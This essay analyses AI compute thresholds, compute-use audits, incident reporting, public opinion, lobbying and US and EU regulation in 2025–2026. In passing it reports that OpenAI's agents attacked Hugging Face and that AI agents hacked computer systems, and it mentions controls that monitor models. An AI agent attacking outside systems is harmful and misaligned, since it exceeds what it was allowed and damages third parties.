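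Anthropic reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work took 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed. Safety research usually takes less compute than training a large model, so 6% of the compute could represent a much larger share of the staff's effort. The shares also depend on how the company classifies its projects, and would rise if it reclassified its routine product tests as safety work.

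Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams and let them monitor such figures. That would come close to a compute-use audit. It would be more useful if every developer used the same categories and the evaluators could challenge how a company classified a project.

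### The rise and repeal of American compute reporting

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their chips.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring the reports regularly, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. The rule would also have covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, even if their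 owners weren't training a large model. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this, according to AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies.

The threshold for clusters fits the one for models. A cluster of this size has about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster with a tenth as many chips would need more than nine months, which is a slow way to train a model above the threshold. But it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a government that wanted to detect runs of that size would have to monitor many more clusters.

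The reports would have been cheap for companies of this size. As an illustration, if 15 companies had each spent 300 hours a year on them at $150 an hour, the total would have been $675,000 a year, excluding the government's own costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using compute thresholds to decide who had to report (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

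The rule would have required companies to supply their own figures and answer the bureau's questions, which is reporting rather than auditing. Its legal basis was also weak. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the rule relied mainly on the executive order and the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had completed the rule. Congress had never passed the reporting duty as a law of its own, so a new president could end it.

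### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

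Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold also have to document their compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can ask to see these records. It therefore already has most of what it needs to audit declared runs, and it can fine developers that break the rules. There appears to be no public case of it recalculating a developer's compute, so it is hard to tell how closely anyone checks the figures. Its power to demand records from cloud providers is also unclear.

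Developers usually know before training starts that a model will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission at that point and send more details when training ends. The early notice would give officials time to prepare, but it would contain little information about the model because the model wouldn't exist yet.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 so that it would identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They feared that 10^25 would cover more models than the Commission could assess. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. This uncertainty is a good reason to review the threshold regularly, as they also recommended, but it is weak support for any particular number.

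### Thresholds in the proposals of 2026

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Without the audit requirement that legislators dropped, it leaves the counting to developers.

In October 2026 a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley and damage startups.

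Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. Erben and colleagues cite estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. If that continued for five years, the same run would cost less than $1.6 million, which many small companies could afford. But legislators can solve this problem without choosing a high threshold. They can exempt small companies, as California does from its heavier duties, or require regular reviews of the threshold.

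Amodei's November 2026 proposals include compulsory audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. According to UA.News, the audits would focus on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Evaluators with that access could probably check compute records too, but a law would have to make this part of their job. The published accounts of the draft bill and of Amodei's proposals don't mention an outside check of the compute total.

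### What Anthropic's figures change

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable in the world. The announcement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

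Erben and colleagues had warned that thresholds could fail if developers greatly improved existing models with relatively little extra training, or if algorithms improved faster than training runs grew. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first but considered the second a pressing problem.

Kaplan's article supports both concerns. It compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before it learns to solve problems by trial and error (reinforcement learning). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 model had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of abilities and GPT-4o scored 127. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

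These comparisons are of loss, not compute, and a compute threshold can include reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. So leaving out the later stages of training doesn't explain why the totals were so low.

The post argues that this is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and 10,000 chips could train it in 36 days. Another forum member pointed out in a reply that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all, so its largest may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

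In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper and colleagues defended thresholds for light duties such as registration. When the duty is light, including the wrong models costs little. If a threshold catches 50 harmless models, companies waste $250,000 when registration costs $5,000 per model, but $100 million when each model needs a $2 million safety assessment. Anthropic's figures show the opposite error, in which a threshold misses capable models. Light duties still help here, because they let legislators lower the threshold without wasting as much money on harmless models.

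Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most rivals' because it thinks it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also blamed the higher threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. That part of the argument is less convincing, because California's narrow definition of an incident was an obstacle however much compute the models had used.

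Anthropic's disclosure therefore weakens the case for relying on a single high threshold but strengthens the case for audits. Outsiders' estimates were wrong about a fact that determines which laws apply, so anyone who believed them would have thought that California's law covered more models than it did. Outsiders learned of the error only because the company chose to tell them.

The disclosure also shows the limits of one audit method. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A regulator who did this in 2026 might have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting when it had trained its models efficiently. That suspicion would have been a good reason to inspect the records, but not to impose a fine.

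An audit that only checks whether total compute exceeds 10^26 would share that threshold's weaknesses. Officials would learn more from a breakdown of how much compute went to pretraining, reinforcement learning and research by AI agents, together with tests of what the models can do. OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as another shared measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that one METR employee, speaking personally, called it a better basis for slowing AI development than compute alone. But the loss also depends on the training data and how text is divided into tokens, and Kaplan warned that companies could manipulate it, so an outside party would have to check that figure too. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including ability tests and auditors based inside the companies.

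### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have a good commercial reason to hide how much compute they use, since rivals could infer from a low total that a company has found a more efficient way to train. Details of the method would be even more valuable to rivals. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators rely mainly on chip counts, running time and utilisation, which are usually less sensitive than a model's design and training data.

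The evidence behind an outside review can be hard to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence involved.

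McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. The safety argument is reasonable for research methods, but much weaker for disclosing whether a model used more or less than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could give the full records to a few auditors, bar them from working for competitors for some years, and publish only the result and any serious disagreement. The auditors would still need strong security, because their files would be valuable to foreign spies.

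The cost of an audit depends heavily on the method. Suppose an audit of records takes 2,000 hours of specialist work at $250 an hour, or $500,000. That is 7% of the cost of a $7 million training run at the European threshold. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, and the audit adds 0.7%. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on one audit a year. Such an audit is cheap for a frontier developer but could be a burden for a small company that had just crossed the lower threshold. Small companies could instead file a simple declaration, and auditors could check a random sample of these declarations.

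If ten frontier developers each paid for one audit a year, the total would be $5 million. At the current American value of a statistical life, the audits would pay for themselves if they prevented about one American death every three years. But an audit of compute can only prevent deaths indirectly, for example by revealing that a model should have gone through safety tests, which then find a fault that the developer repairs. If the tests are poor, an accurate count of the compute won't make the model safer.

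The scheme in the Oxford study would be far more expensive than an audit of records, because governments would have to develop new hardware and install it in data centres around the world. It may still be worth paying for if it makes an agreement between rival states possible. Governments can start by auditing records to find out how often companies' figures are wrong, then decide whether to pay for the hardware.

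## Which causes of neglect apply to AI

Incident reporting and audits of compute records both look cheap for a frontier developer, so cost is unlikely to be the reason if governments neglect them. Five other causes might explain the neglect: catastrophes are rare, voters don't reward prevention, the costs fall on a few companies, states compete, and often no agency is responsible. Each cause implies a prediction about AI rules that we can roughly test against events since 2024.

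### Frequent failures, none of them catastrophic

Wiener expects people to neglect dangers they have never seen. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, but smaller AI failures were in the news throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The difference fits Wiener's theory, because people had recently heard about hacking by AI agents. But a third of the public is a large share to worry about an unprecedented danger. In April 2025, 56% of Americans were already worried that AI would threaten humanity's future, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025).

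Officials also reacted quickly. According to Hoefer, the White House demanded immediate incident reports and federal agencies issued practices on incident response, both within about a week of Anthropic's October disclosure of the visa applications. The agencies had probably been drafting those practices for some time, so the disclosure may have affected their timing more than their content.

The EU's binding reporting duty began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, both before the summer's breaches, so legislators didn't need a focusing event to act. But inexperience may have affected what they wrote. They defined incidents mainly by death and serious damage, and the failures that followed were mostly near misses.

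No comparable event has drawn attention to compute audits. The nearest thing is Anthropic's disclosure that outsiders had overestimated its compute, which harmed nobody.

### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The clearest evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. The survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and 65% had said too little in the spring, so the demand for regulation didn't depend on that incident.

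An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to choose between them on that issue.

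University of Maryland researchers came closest to asking about audits of how much compute developers use, but their question was about audits of how software behaves. In their summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, 78% supported letting the government audit AI software already in use and make companies fix any problems, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats (RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025)).

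These questions didn't mention a price, and leaving it out often inflates support. The omission probably makes little difference here, because a $3 million-a-year incident-reporting system would cost each American about a penny a year.

### What voters did in November 2026

AI mattered in the midterm elections, but mostly because of data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction and sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though people can name many major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and Wisconsin voters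 ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a poll before the election.

Opposition to data centres may have helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of local data centres preferred Democratic House candidates to Republican ones by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether the opposition or the preference for Democrats came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because President Trump supported them.

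When the researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. People object to a new data centre because they live near it, while a missing rule on incident reports affects nobody in particular. The elections therefore don't contradict Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters fail to reward preparedness.

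Three legislators who wrote state AI laws ran for Congress, a more direct but very small test. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. No published evidence shows that incident reporting decided any of these races.

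Politicians may act on the result anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that some members of Congress see it as a mandate to confront technology companies. If they believe people voted for AI regulation, they may pass some, even if the voters were mainly thinking about their electricity bills.

### Lobbying, campaign money and state laws

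Rules that put their costs on a few companies are likely to meet organised resistance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each reported spending more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any previous quarter. Their filings add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), although the watchdog group POGO put the total at $7.5 million.

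In one quarter, three companies spent nearly twice as much on lobbying as incident reporting might cost the whole industry in a year. They must be spending this much because they have more at stake than paperwork, including export controls, electricity costs and the testing of new models. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025. Software and services companies employed only 30% of them, so many of the others were probably working on rules on how hospitals or banks use AI.

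An advocate quoted by Infobae complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That isn't true of campaign spending:

- Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Half of the $80 million that its super PAC raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

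In the Bores race, the losing side spent $15 million and the winning side $8 million. Leading the Future's victory also lost it support, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The elections therefore don't show whether AI money can decide a close race.

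The AI industry has had mixed success in opposing state laws. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first AI safety bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection was serious, and Anthropic's later figures on compute strengthened it. It also supported passing a different law, and a year later Newsom signed one, SB 53.

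Companies fared worse when they asked the federal government to override the states. In 2025, the president's tax and spending bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws and would have denied federal money to states that broke it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors had opposed it, so the companies faced opponents who were also organised and had their own powers to protect. That September a House Republican introduced a temporary version (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*), and in December the president issued an executive order against state rules, but California's law is still in force.

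Concentrated costs therefore predict the details of AI laws better than whether they pass. In SB 53, California's legislators kept incident reporting, which mostly takes staff time, and dropped the audits that would have let outsiders inspect a company.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the loudest calls for regulation come from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would go well beyond audits by letting the government block risky training and making developers wait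 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often by keeping competitors out.

Several facts support Sacks. A $500,000 audit is cheap for a frontier developer but would take 10% of the revenue of a startup that brings in $5 million. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Established companies could then help write the rules for their future rivals. OpenAI has also lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It would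 help them warn one another about dangerous failures, but in most industries an agreement among the leading companies to slow down would look like a cartel.

Other parts of the plan would hurt the companies that propose it. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. A power to block training would first affect whoever trains the most capable models. Opponents of the rules have money at stake too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow them. So knowing who benefits from a rule isn't enough to judge whether it is good.

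Besides exempting small companies, legislators can reduce the risk of capture by giving enforcement to a public agency and letting it assign the auditors. If the large developers then stopped supporting the law, that would suggest Sacks is right.

The charge is much weaker against incident reporting, because a requirement that costs around $12,000 per report and applies only to large developers would keep hardly any companies out of the market.

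### China as an argument for and against rules

The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down AI because China might gain an advantage. Such rivalry gives a government reason to resist rules that delay its companies or expose their secrets, but little reason to resist requiring a short report after a failure. The White House acted roughly in line with this in October 2026, when it demanded immediate incident reports while still opposing a slowdown.

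Polls about competing with China on AI get different answers depending on whether people have to choose between speed and caution. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet most also wanted development to slow down (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). When a December 2025 survey made 1,001 voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a similar majority of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers might change if China really did take the lead.

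Rivalry can also support regulation. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for companies that refused. Companies would not need the agency's approval to release a model, according to King & Spalding. Rivalry also supports reporting, because a government that fears China should want to know immediately when someone steals a model's weights. For audits, it gives reasons both for and against. A slowdown agreed with China would need outside checks on compute, but American companies would have to trust the auditors with information that Chinese developers would like to have.

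### Who would be responsible

In October 2026 the White House gave responsibility for AI to a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. This is progress on the gap that Livermore described in 2022, but the task force can't write binding rules for companies on its own authority.

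The government's other step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

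Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

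If the companies keep to these dates, they will go from a promise to working auditors in about three months, far faster than anything in the history of DNA screening. But the audits will be weaker than the name suggests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law governs those auditors' work and lets regulators punish them. The accord's four layers also don't include a check on compute.

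The signers of the White House AI accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

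| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some harms to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |

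Any of the three would give one agency clear responsibility, which neither the accord nor the task force does. None had become law by early December 2026. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature, so determined opponents can block it even if most voters and several large developers want it.

### The forced withdrawal of two models

Governments have not entirely neglected the risks of new AI models. Early in June 2026 the White House invited developers to submit models for voluntary cybersecurity tests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on July 1. Kommersant's *FT* (2026) names the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and adds that the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure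 in DC* (2026) attributes the intervention to cybersecurity concerns. The government intervened even though it had no general requirement for AI companies to report incidents.

The department most likely used export controls because existing law let it act without asking Congress. It had no such power to demand regular incident reports, and its plan for compute reports had lapsed in 2025. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

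Poor information can also make drastic action look sensible. Suppose a warning about a model has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the model will cause $2 billion in harm unless officials withdraw it, which would cost $200 million. The expected harm is $400 million, twice the cost of withdrawal, so officials should withdraw the model. If better evidence could show in time which warnings were right, they would withdraw it only one time in five and save an average of $160 million per warning. That is more than 50 times the annual cost of a reporting system that costs $3 million a year to run.

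But incident reports might not have provided that evidence in June, because officials were worried about what the models could do, and tests before release measure that more directly than reports of past failures. There is also a case for keeping a strong power in reserve and using it briefly, instead of imposing permanent duties on every large developer, but anyone who prefers this has to explain how officials will know when to use it.

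The response to COVID-19 followed a similar course. Few governments had paid for sewage monitoring, and many later closed schools and businesses. DNA screening is also cheap, and the United States still lacks it for buyers without federal funds, but no attack has prompted a drastic response. Governments that skip cheap prevention may therefore overreact only when an alarming event occurs and they have a power they can use at once. Two examples are too few to establish a general rule.

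### Predictions and outcomes

Missing responsibility fits the American record best, and inattention fits it worst. Despite public demand and support from several companies, no permanent federal agency has power over either measure.

| Cause | Prediction | Incident reporting | Compute-use audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Little interest before a disaster | Mostly wrong: the EU and California acted before the 2026 incidents, though their rules miss most near misses | Plausible: no scandal has drawn attention to them |
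| Votes | No reward for prevention, and little punishment for neglect | Partly right: most Americans want more regulation, but data centres mattered more in the elections | Untested: 78% support audits of AI in use, which is a different measure |
| Concentrated costs | Companies defeat or weaken the rules | Partly right: California kept the duty but cut the maximum fine | Right so far: California dropped its audit requirement, and the accord's auditors don't have to check compute |
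| Rivalry | Resistance to rules that slow companies or expose secrets | Little obstacle: the White House demands reports while opposing a slowdown | Unclear: audits could expose secrets, but an agreement with China would need them |
| Missing responsibility | No agency acts | Right for the federal government, which has a temporary task force; wrong for the EU and some states | Right for the United States; the European Commission can demand developers' records but has no public record of checking their totals |
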